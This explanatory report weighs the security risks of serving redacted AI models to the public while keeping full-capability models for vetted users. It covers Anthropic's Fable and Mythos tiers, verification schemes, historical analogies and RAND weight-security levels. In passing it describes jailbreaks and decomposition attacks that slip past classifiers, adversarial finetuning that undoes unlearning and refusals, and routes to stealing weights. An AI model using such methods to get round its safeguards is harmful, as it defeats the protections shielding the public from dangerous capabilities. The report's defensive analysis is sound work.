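# Security risks of keeping full-capability AI models for vetted users

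## Redacted models, full models and the privileged tier

Large AI models learn from huge amounts of text, and some of what they learn is both useful and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software helps the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. In biology the two uses can be even closer. When Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, launched its Mythos 5 model in June 2026, it described a test on the viruses that carry gene therapies into the body. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein models at this, although the company had not explicitly trained them for it. Anthropic warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

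An ability like this is a restricted capability if the developer wants to withhold it from the general public. Withholding it from everybody would deprive virologists and security teams who have good uses for it, so developers look for ways to offer the public a model that cannot or will not use the capability, while a privileged tier of vetted users keeps access. The protection this gives depends heavily on where the capability is kept when the public can't use it.

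### Weights, and why absent differs from blocked

A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training adjusts and the model uses to compute every answer. They fit in ordinary computer files. A company that sells access to a model normally keeps those files on servers it controls. A user sends a request over the internet, and the servers run the model and send back the answer. The developer applies all its controls during this exchange. It can check who is asking, screen both the request and the answer, keep a log, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 after the June launch and restored it to a set of US organisations once the US government approved, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later version.

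Someone who copies the weights no longer needs that route. With enough hardware, they can run the model themselves without screening or logging, and nobody can switch it off. They can also finetune it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. Finetuning costs far less than training a model from nothing, and it can undo a model's training to refuse requests. Adversarial finetuning is finetuning by an attacker who holds the weights and wants to restore a capability that the developer removed.

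RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of these files from security level 1 (SL1), which is enough against amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Someone without access to the files can still copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them.

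Redaction produces a model whose weights lack a restricted capability, or nearly so. A full model is one whose weights contain it. The two can look identical to an ordinary user. If a public model gives no useful answer to a question about making a virus more dangerous, its weights may not contain the knowledge, or they may contain it while something blocks the answer. An attacker needs only a way around the block to use a blocked capability, but needs data, computing power and some skill to train a missing one into the model.

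### Ways to withhold a capability

Safeguards leave the capability in the weights and try to block its use. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests and answers, and monitor traffic for patterns that can't be seen in a single message. Attackers try to get past these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or staging a request to avoid being blocked. Opinions differ on how well the best safeguards work. Rathi and Radford (2026) wrote in February, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, that even classifier defences fall to jailbreaks that are easy to find. Four months later, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours testing its new classifiers, in a scheme that pays for discovered flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works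 across many requests. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible, and aims to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough to develop that it can catch the attacker before the method spreads.

Unlearning is meant to redact a model by removing a capability it already has, but the removal is often incomplete. One of the stronger methods, RMU, retrains the model so that text on the forbidden subject produces a random internal pattern, while other text still produces the usual one. Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which a few steps of adversarial finetuning undid current unlearning methods. Wybitul (2025) warns in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that many of these methods hide knowledge without removing it. An unlearned model can therefore pass every external test and still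 be close to a full model for anyone who has its weights.

In data filtering, a classifier marks texts about the restricted capability, and the developer leaves them out of training. Rathi and Radford, who used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, filtered individual tokens (words or pieces of words) as well as whole documents, since an otherwise harmless document may contain a few lines of restricted material. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from stray phrases in English documents. They also say that most leading developers already do some basic filtering. Filtering redacts the model for everyone, so a developer with a privileged tier has to give vetted users the capability some other way.

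A removable module is a separate set of weights inside a single model. It holds one capability, and the developer can leave it out when the model runs. For this to work, training has to confine what the model learns about a subject such as virology to the module.

### Four arrangements

Combining these methods with a privileged tier gives four basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the public gets | What the privileged tier gets | Where the restricted capability is |
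|---|---|---|---|
| A | The full model behind safeguards | The same model with some safeguards lifted | In the one set of weights that serves everybody |
| B | A redacted model | A separate full model | In the full model's weights only |
| C | The model without its removable module | The model with the module | In the module, if the separation worked |
| D | A redacted model | Nothing more than the public gets | Nowhere |

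Arrangement A is the easiest to run because the developer trains only one model and can change users' permissions by editing settings, within minutes if necessary. The drawback is that every server that handles public requests also holds the restricted capability.

Arrangement B needs two models. Wybitul calls separate models the most straightforward way to enforce permissions, and a robust one, because no jailbreak can extract knowledge that a model lacks, but rejects the idea as impractical because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of variants. Wybitul is assuming many kinds of restricted knowledge, each with its own group of permitted users. A developer that is worried about only one or two fields, and is content with a single privileged tier, could manage with two models. For their experiments, Rathi and Radford trained models on filtered text and comparison models of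 the same sizes on the full text. A developer could do the same, then release a filtered model to the public and keep a full one for users it trusts. It would still have to pay for a second training run, which is very expensive for the largest models.

Arrangement C would avoid the second run. In Wybitul's version, the model activates a virology module whenever it needs virology, a mechanism outside the model detects the activation, and the system checks whether the user has permission to continue. An attacker who avoided detection by keeping the module inactive would also lose access to its knowledge. Wybitul presented this as theory, without experiments.

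Arrangement D has no privileged tier, so a hospital researcher gets the same redacted model as everyone else and loses the benefits of a full model. It is still the natural baseline for the other three arrangements, because there is no full model for anyone to steal or misuse.

### Fable and Mythos

Arrangement A is the leading commercial practice of 2026, and the clearest example is Anthropic's pair of models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a first model of this class, Mythos Preview, only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under Project Glasswing. On June 9, it launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Anthropic explained that the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs without some of the safeguards.

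Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement of November 9, again describes the successors as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The published test scores are consistent with a shared underlying model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

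When Fable 5 appeared, its classifiers screened for requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The system normally passed a flagged request to a less capable model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it, and told the user so. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback and that in those sessions Fable performed practically as well as Mythos. Fable's own weights still contain all of Mythos's capabilities, and the classifiers restrict access to the dangerous ones, though to the user this looks a little like arrangement B because a weaker model answers the dangerous question.

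Anthropic at first had Fable 5 send almost every biology question to the weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains how the company narrowed the block. With advice from outside experts, staff rewrote the rules the classifier learns from and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 now answered most questions about symptoms or lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology and drug development.

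Vetted users get different access depending on their field. At the June launch, the Glasswing partners received the model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a separate program for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. The Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program now provide such access on a standing basis. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes it as access "with adjusted safeguards", which is arrangement A.

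Like Mythos, Claude Opus 5.5 contains restricted capabilities, although Anthropic also sells it to the public. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on the hacking test CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users could have. In Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 5.5 was also better at rediscovering known software vulnerabilities and designing proteins. A model's price tier, or the name of the program that governs it, is therefore a poor guide to the capabilities in its weights.

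Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported in June that OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* promises selected institutions "a less restricted version of our services". That wording suggests arrangement A, but it does not establish whether the weights are the same.

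### Who gets into the privileged tier

A privileged tier needs a way to tell a virologist from someone posing as one. The text of a request seldom helps. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful question into a series of innocent-looking ones, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack. Users can also lie about their job or purpose.

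Wybitul therefore proposes relying on credentials that are hard to forge. The developer works with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories and assigns each a form of verification. In the paper's sketch for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, laboratory protocols for gene editing require proof of identity, and information on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. If the user lacks the credential for an answer, the system refuses and explains which verification is needed. In doubtful cases, it can answer and keep a closer log. Identity checks cost under two dollars per user, and Wybitul estimates that only 0.85% of queries would need verification even if every question about pathogens required it. However, the proposal ties real names to sensitive questions and may shut out researchers in countries that issue no suitable certificate.

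Anthropic's cyber scheme resembles this proposal. In October 2026 it moved from one level of access to three, all of which include Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply from an ordinary paid account with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and the company aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. It lets them develop working exploits and have up to 75 users. Applicants must document their competence, for instance with professional certificates or a redacted test report. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together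 with the US government.

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data are forbidden at every access level, and classifiers may still interrupt permitted work. By default, Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. Organisations must attest to their own security measures, and the requirements are stricter at higher levels.

An earlier October version of the program's rules lets Anthropic turn down an organisation for reasons including the risk that someone will divert the capability to other uses and the risk that a government will compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Even so, the privileged tier has grown quickly. In June it was a small group of partners, and by the autumn an independent researcher with a passport and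 a paid subscription could apply to join.

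## The argument that keeping a full model defeats redaction

To serve a privileged tier, a developer has to keep the restricted capability in some set of weights, even if the public never touches them. A simple argument concludes that redacting the public model was then wasted effort:

1. Redaction protects people because the restricted capability is in no weights at all, so an attacker has nothing to take.
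2. A privileged tier requires a full model.
3. An attacker can take anything that exists, and nobody can recall weights once they are out.
4. Therefore redaction combined with a privileged tier does not protect people.

If this argument is right, arrangement B (a redacted public model and a separate full model) is no safer than arrangement A (one full model behind safeguards). A developer who wanted real protection would have to choose arrangement D and give vetted scientists nothing extra. Each premise is partly true, but the conclusion is much too strong.

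### Testing the premises

Premise 1 leaves out part of what redaction does. Redaction gives thieves nothing to steal, but it also stops attackers who only use the public model because, as Wybitul notes, the knowledge they want isn't in it. Someone could spend months trying to jailbreak a properly redacted model and learn nothing about dangerous viruses, even if a full model is running elsewhere.

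Redaction also hinders people who finetune weights that a developer has published. They can remove a full model's refusals, but they would have to train the missing knowledge into a redacted model. A full model kept on the developer's servers doesn't help them. All this assumes that the redaction worked. If the developer used an unlearning method that only hides knowledge, premise 1 is false, and attackers also have a reason to steal the public model.

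Premise 2, that a privileged tier requires a full model, is close to true by definition, because vetted users can't use a capability that no weights contain. But each model in the tier may need only the capabilities its users work with. A model for virologists, for example, doesn't have to be good at hacking. A developer could also keep a model for the length of a project and then delete it. These choices limit what an attacker can get and for how long, but they don't eliminate the exposure.

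The strongest part of premise 3 is that nobody can recall stolen weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language model to researchers, deciding case by case who would get access. The weights leaked online one week after Meta began taking requests, according to Brammer's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023), and Meta could not delete the copies already in circulation. Meta had chosen what Brammer calls "gated downloadable access", in which approved people receive the files themselves. Users of a hosted model have only what Brammer calls query access. The LLaMA leak is therefore strong evidence against giving vetted people a full model's files, but weaker evidence against hosting the model and letting them query it.

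Premise 3 also includes the claim that an attacker can take anything that exists, which is true only in the sense that no protection is perfect. This leaves out which attackers could succeed and what resources they would need. The conclusion follows only if every attacker who matters will succeed, or if a single success will give the capability to all the others.

It helps to write out the routes. Let *J* stand for a successful jailbreak of the public model, *V* for getting in through the privileged tier, *T* for theft of the full weights, and *R* for training the capability back into a redacted model. An attacker gets the capability if any available route works:

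- Arrangement A: *J* or *V* or *T*
- Arrangement B: *R* or *V* or *T*
- Arrangement D: *R*

The claim that the full model defeats redaction rests on comparing B with D. B is worse than D because it adds *V* and *T*. But whether redacting the public model was worth it depends on comparing B with A, where *R* replaces *J*. If *V* and *T* are equally likely to work in A and B, B is safer whenever retraining is less likely to succeed than jailbreaking in the cases where *V* and *T* have both failed. Replacing *J* with *R* gains nothing only if *V* or *T* is practically certain to work.

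The argument does show that the overall risk can't fall below the chance that someone gains unauthorized access to the full model, however well the public model is redacted.

### Which attackers redaction stops

The size of the gain depends on the attacker. In the table below, a casual user types requests and may copy a jailbreak from the internet. A skilled jailbreaker invents new ones but doesn't break into computers or use forged documents. A criminal group also buys stolen passwords and bribes people. A state service can do all of this and run a long operation against the developer's own network. The entries are deductions from where each arrangement keeps the capability, not measurements. They assume that the redaction worked and that the developer publishes no weights.

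| Attacker | A: full model behind safeguards | B: redacted public model, separate full model | C: removable module | D: redacted model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Open when a ready-made jailbreak works | Closed | Closed if the separation worked | Closed |
| Skilled jailbreaker | Open, given time | Closed | Closed if public servers lack the module; possibly open if a request can trigger it | Closed |
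| Criminal group | Open, by jailbreak or through a stolen privileged account | Open, through a stolen privileged account | Open, through a stolen privileged account | No full model to reach; the group would have to train the capability into a model |
| State service | Open, by theft of the weights or any easier route | Open, by theft of the full weights or through a privileged account | Open, by theft of the module and the rest of the model, or through a privileged account | No full model to steal; open if the service trains the capability into a model |

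B does as well as D against casual users and jailbreakers. It has much the same weakness as A against criminal groups and state services, although a criminal group can no longer use a jailbreak instead. If the developer published the public model's weights, almost anyone who can finetune could use the route in A, but using it in B or D would also require supplying the missing knowledge.

A defender of the argument could reply that the top two rows hardly matter, since an amateur couldn't build a virus or shut down a power grid even with the model's help. That is partly true, but the help is most useful to people who have some competence and no access to experts. A state service capable of stealing a model from an AI company already employs good hackers and probably has biologists to call on, so it may gain comparatively little from the theft. Wybitul cites a study by Götting and colleagues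 in which leading models outperformed 94% of expert virologists on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. Keeping that knowledge from a moderately skilled person with bad intentions seems to have some value, even if a foreign intelligence service could still get it.

The more serious objection is that a state service or a group of hackers could steal the full weights and publish them, and even casual users could then download them.

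### A model in a vault and a model with 10,000 users

Suppose a developer trains a full model, copies it to an encrypted drive, locks the drive in a vault and erases every other copy it knows of, perhaps to have the model ready for an epidemic. Jailbreaks, stolen passwords and distillation all need a running model, so they don't work while this one is switched off. Somebody could still steal the drive, an employee could have copied the model before the drive was locked away, or the developer could have missed a backup. These are risks of existence, meaning that they are present even if nobody ever uses the model.

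Now suppose 10,000 vetted people use the same model every working day. Its weights sit in the memory of many servers, which engineers need to access for maintenance. If attackers took over only one in a thousand user accounts each year, they would have ten. A vetted user might also misuse the model in their own name, and someone could use the model's many daily answers for distillation. These risks come from use of the model, but heavy use also makes theft of the weights more likely, because many connected machines are harder to guard than one drive in a vault.

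The three premises apply equally to the vault and the busy service, so the argument leads to the same conclusion about both. That is a good reason not to rely on it when making decisions. The argument covers only whether to keep a full model, but a developer can also decide how many people may use the model, how many machines it runs on and for how long.

Account misuse and theft of the weights also differ in how long the criminal can use the model. When a developer discovers that a criminal is using a virologist's account, it can close the account. The criminal keeps the answers already received but gets no more. Someone who steals the weights can keep using the model for as long as they have hardware to run it. Account misuse is probably more frequent than theft of the weights.

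### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost control of EternalBlue, a secret tool it used constantly to break into computers through a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. The US government, most likely the NSA itself, found the flaw some time before 2014, according to *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, an essay on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. Telling Microsoft would have protected Windows users everywhere but deprived the agency of its tool. The NSA kept the flaw secret and used EternalBlue for more than five years. A former employee called the quality of the intelligence it could yield "unreal", but people at the agency also worried about what would happen if anyone else got hold of it.

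A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the NSA's hacking tool. When the NSA realised this, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later, on April 14. The next day, Hackett (2017) wrote that the release was not a "Microsoft apocalypse" after all.

On May 12, criminals used the flaw to infect computers in at least 150 countries with WannaCry, a program that locks a victim's files and demands a ransom (Fortune, 2017). The patch was two months old, but many people hadn't installed it. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) lists hospitals, businesses and governments among those affected, and compares the loss of the tool to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. It also mentions another leak that year, in which vulnerabilities stored by the CIA appeared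 on WikiLeaks.

The leak is good evidence for premise 3, because an agency that specializes in secrecy failed to keep a small, extremely valuable file secret. It also supplies the argument's missing step. Once the Shadow Brokers had published the tool, whoever wrote WannaCry could use it without breaking into the NSA, so the difference between the bottom row of the table and the rows above it had largely disappeared.

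Even so, as far as anyone has established, most criminals didn't have EternalBlue for years. The damage would presumably have come sooner if the NSA had given the tool to every Windows user on the first day, with a filter to discourage misuse. Similarly, a redacted public model that kept a capability from most people for several years would protect people during that time, even if the full model leaked later.

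A secret can also lose its value without being stolen, because others may discover it independently. Schneier and two Harvard colleagues examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and concluded that 15 to 20% are rediscovered within a year. RAND researchers, using much less data, put the rate below 6%. Schneier cautions on his blog that the two studies asked slightly different questions. If the rates stayed constant for five years, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw would be 56% to 67% on the Harvard figures and at most 27% on RAND's. For AI, the equivalent is another developer training a model with the same ability. Neither redacting a model nor guarding the full version well protects against that.

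The comparison between EternalBlue and a set of weights fails because Microsoft could patch the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Schneier thinks that Microsoft's March update prevented "a true disaster", because only unpatched machines were still vulnerable when WannaCry arrived. The update made every stolen copy of EternalBlue less useful. No similar update could protect people from a stolen model with knowledge of virology. Defenders can do more against hacking, for instance by using the full model to find and fix flaws before criminals get a similar one. But criminals could keep using a stolen model to find new flaws after defenders fix the old ones.

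Schneier proposes that governments keep a vulnerability secret for at most six months, with six more allowed in exceptional cases. A developer could put a similar time limit on a full model, but it would do less good. Disclosing a vulnerability leads to a patch, which also works against thieves who already have the exploit, whereas deleting a full model has no effect on copies already stolen.

A full model's weights are in one respect easier to protect than an intelligence agency's exploits, because vetted users can query the model without the weights leaving the developer's servers. To use an exploit, the agency has to run it against somebody else's computer, where the victim may be able to capture and study it.

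### Smallpox

The official stocks of smallpox virus are a much closer parallel to the model in the vault. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*, only two facilities have been authorised to keep the virus since 1983. One is at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994, when Russia moved its stock to VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia.

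Researchers who want to work with the live virus need WHO's permission. In 2018, WHO approved ten projects, according to its *Smallpox eradication* (2019), a report on whether to destroy the stocks. The same year, US regulators approved the first drug for treating smallpox. WHO's member states had set a 1999 deadline for destroying the virus but did not meet it. In 2024 they endorsed keeping the virus for research, with a review planned for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Inspectors visit each facility about every two years. WHO (2026) reported no issues that required immediate correction after the spring 2026 visit to Atlanta.

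*Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020) notes that no case of smallpox has occurred anywhere since 1978. Two governments have therefore kept an extremely dangerous virus for more than forty years without any known theft leading to an outbreak. The claim that "anything that exists can be taken" may still be true of the virus, but it is a poor prediction of what happened.

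The record is only partly reassuring. The Moscow institute had poor physical security, and Russia moved its stock without WHO's prior approval. Meyer and colleagues repeat the claim by Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet bioweapons program, that the Soviet Union turned smallpox into a weapon. They also think that secret stocks may exist elsewhere.

On July 1, 2014, a scientist clearing a shared cold room in a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory found twelve forgotten cardboard boxes on a back shelf. The laboratory was on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington. The boxes contained 327 sealed vials of biological material, six of them labelled as smallpox. The labels dated from about 1946 to 1964, according to the agency's own review, FDA (2016). Nobody could establish who had made the vials or how they had reached the room.

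The agency hadn't made a complete inventory of its laboratories when smallpox was eradicated in 1980, or when stricter federal rules on dangerous organisms took effect in 2003. No single person was responsible for the room's contents. Stobbe (2014) reported in *Old vials of smallpox found in US storage room* that officials at first thought the virus might be dead. Tests later found live virus in all six vials, according to WHO. The CDC destroyed them in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

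For decades, then, the world had at least one stock beyond the official two, and nobody guarded it because nobody knew it existed. A developer could easily lose track of copies of a model in the same way. Training a large model usually produces a series of intermediate versions, and teams make further copies for testing, finetuning and backup. Securing the official full model does not protect a copy that a former employee left in a storage account. The developer would need a complete list of copies and a person responsible for each.

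Such a list is harder to check for weights than for vials. An inventory would reveal a stolen vial but not a copied file, because the original file stays where it was. WHO officials could watch the CDC destroy the vials from the cold room, but watching a developer erase a drive doesn't rule out other copies. A thief could also copy the virus by growing more of it, but would need a laboratory and take on some personal risk.

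The smallpox stocks are also safe partly because so few people use them. Ten approved projects involve far less access than 10,000 daily users, and a company that funds a full model by selling access will be reluctant to restrict it that tightly. The good record of the two repositories supports keeping a full model under similar restrictions, but it is much weaker evidence for the safety of a large commercial tier.

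An experiment with horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, complicates the case for destroying the smallpox stocks. In March 2017, the American company Tonix announced that a Canadian scientist had made horsepox from synthetic DNA. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) describes this as the first synthesis of a virus from that family. According to Meyer and colleagues, the work cost about $100,000 and took around six months. They conclude that smallpox could return even if all existing stocks, including any secret ones, were destroyed.

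In 2015, an expert group told WHO that the risk of smallpox re-emerging had increased, because making the virus from sequence information would become easier and cheaper (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2016). In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argues that the greatest danger in the horsepox experiment came from the published information, since synthesis offers a way around the controls on the two remaining stocks of smallpox virus. After the experiment, US officials and DNA manufacturers began considering how to strengthen the screening of DNA orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

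The same reasoning applies to arrangement D. A developer that never trains a full model removes one thing an attacker could steal, but textbooks, research papers and other companies' models remain available. The risk added by keeping a full model is therefore the difference between the risks under B and D, and the risk under D is not zero. Refusing access could even lead others to build their own. The horsepox researchers said they wanted a better vaccine, and Inglesby notes that the CDC would have been willing to share its own strain, which would have made the synthesis unnecessary. Vetted researchers who can't use a developer's full model might likewise train their own and guard it less well.

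The comparison with weights is imperfect here too. The horsepox team ordered its DNA from a commercial supplier, which could have refused the order, but someone training a capability into an AI model may not need a supplier. A company that rents out computers could check its customers, but it could not stop a person who already has the texts and owns the machines. How much work that person would face depends on what knowledge remains in the redacted model.

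## Theft of the full model's weights

A thief who copies a full model's weights does not have to train the restricted capability into a redacted model. A RAND study (Nevo et al., 2024) compared the cost of training a leading model with the cost of running one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model would cost a thief less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) but might be able to infer it from the weights.

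The chance of such a theft depends on the attacker and the defences, and also on how many places hold the files.

### Attackers, attacks and security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff from leading AI companies. They listed 38 attacks that could help someone get a model's weights and sorted them into nine categories. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against real targets.

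Four of the categories cover ordinary hacking. An attacker might exploit a software flaw to run code on a company machine, steal an employee's login, break the system that checks logins, or bypass it by finding a poorly protected copy of the weights. A fifth category is specific to AI and includes distillation. The remaining four involve equipment, buildings and people. Attackers can pick up signals that leak from a computer, or reach into a network that has no outside connection. They can enter a building secretly or by armed force. They can tamper with hardware or software before the company buys it. They can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get one of their own people hired. Strong defences in one area don't make up for weak ones in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights if someone bribes an engineer.

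The attacks vary widely in difficulty. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that can give the buyer full remote control of a device, but large stocks of zero-days, software flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about, belong mostly to states. RAND therefore grades operations by their capacity, from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The grade applies to each operation, so an intelligence service might make an OC4 effort against most companies and save an OC5 effort for the one it cares about most.

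The experts judged how feasible each attack would be for each grade of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with only standard defences. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company may therefore learn very little from years of fighting off criminals about how it would cope with those eight attacks.

Each security level is the protection a developer needs against operations of the matching grade.

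| Level | Operations it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attacks, and experienced hackers' untargeted ones | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services, which can mount more than 100 a year | Four |
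| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful | Eight |

Most SL3 measures give attackers fewer ways to reach the weights. The developer stores the weights centrally on dedicated machines. Staff work with a model through software that makes copying the weights difficult, and more than one person has to approve sensitive operations. The developer also runs a program against insider threats and hires an elite outside team to attempt break-ins. RAND advises planning as though the attacker already has some unexpected access, as an insider would.

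At SL4, the developer builds the most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software alone. It physically limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Confidential computing, a set of chip features, hides the weights from the rest of the computer even while the model is running. The developer also bans electronic devices near the equipment, vets its investors and occasionally tests employees' integrity. RAND expects these measures to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the lower levels do.

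At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers, and even authorised staff work under supervision. RAND says such a system "could plausibly" stop most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

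The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top two levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The levels summarize informed opinion, and there are too few public cases of stolen weights to test them against.

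### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the highest level, SL5, into detailed rules. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from the leading developers. By 2028 or 2029, the group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The first version concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to carry out the attack.

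In this design, the developer trains and uses its models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, only systems called weight enclaves handle the protected weights directly, and each enclave occupies a single facility. A physical limit on the data leaving each enclave should stop a thief from sending the weights out even if the other defences fail.

Ordinary tasks would take much longer in these enclaves. A researcher who wants to look inside the model can't type a few commands and see what happens, because the proposed rules ban interactive coding. Every program has to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs. At least two authorised people must be present in the protected areas at all times, and somebody with the highest clearance has to escort everyone who lacks it, including suppliers. The rooms have no wireless equipment and normally no windows.

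Large files would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model at several sites at once. Data from outside would stay in a separate area until software had screened it, and people would check whatever the software flagged. Elsewhere on the closed network, researchers could still try out new code quickly in confined environments.

Developers can't yet buy everything on the list. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the computer's main processor for protection, and chip makers don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so developers would have to negotiate with manufacturers early. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

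The draft is a poor fit for a privileged tier. It is written mainly for a developer that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, so the closed network gives outside customers no access. A virologist could not log in from a university. The developer could bring the virologist to a protected site or build one nearby, since the network may include remote offices that meet all the rules. That might work for a handful of projects, like the smallpox projects that WHO approves, but hardly for thousands of daily users.

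Anthropic already has a tier that runs on closed networks, though not under these rules. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work that refuse fewer requests. They run in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret data, and every user has at least a Secret clearance and works inside an accredited network. A closed network makes theft harder, but it can also leave the developer unable to see misuse, and Anthropic said that it did not monitor how people used these models.

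### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has looked closely at how the two companies protect their models, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers that far below what it would take to stop a state like China.

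Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains better and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow their work on new models. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

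Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt exactly where the company falls around SL3, although an outsider can overlook weaknesses as easily as strengths. The objection matters little for state attackers, because Anthropic itself says its defences don't cover them.

Anthropic protects the weights of its more capable models under its own ASL-3 standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3. According to the company's February risk report, the standard covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources or state backing, and what the company calls sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently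 achieved". When it introduced the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it likewise aimed them at non-state attackers.

Anthropic kept the exclusions in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's next report. Anthropic added that no leading developer, itself included, could yet stop attackers of this kind. It also disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the AI commentator thezvi argued that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and that ASL-3 precautions were inadequate for it.

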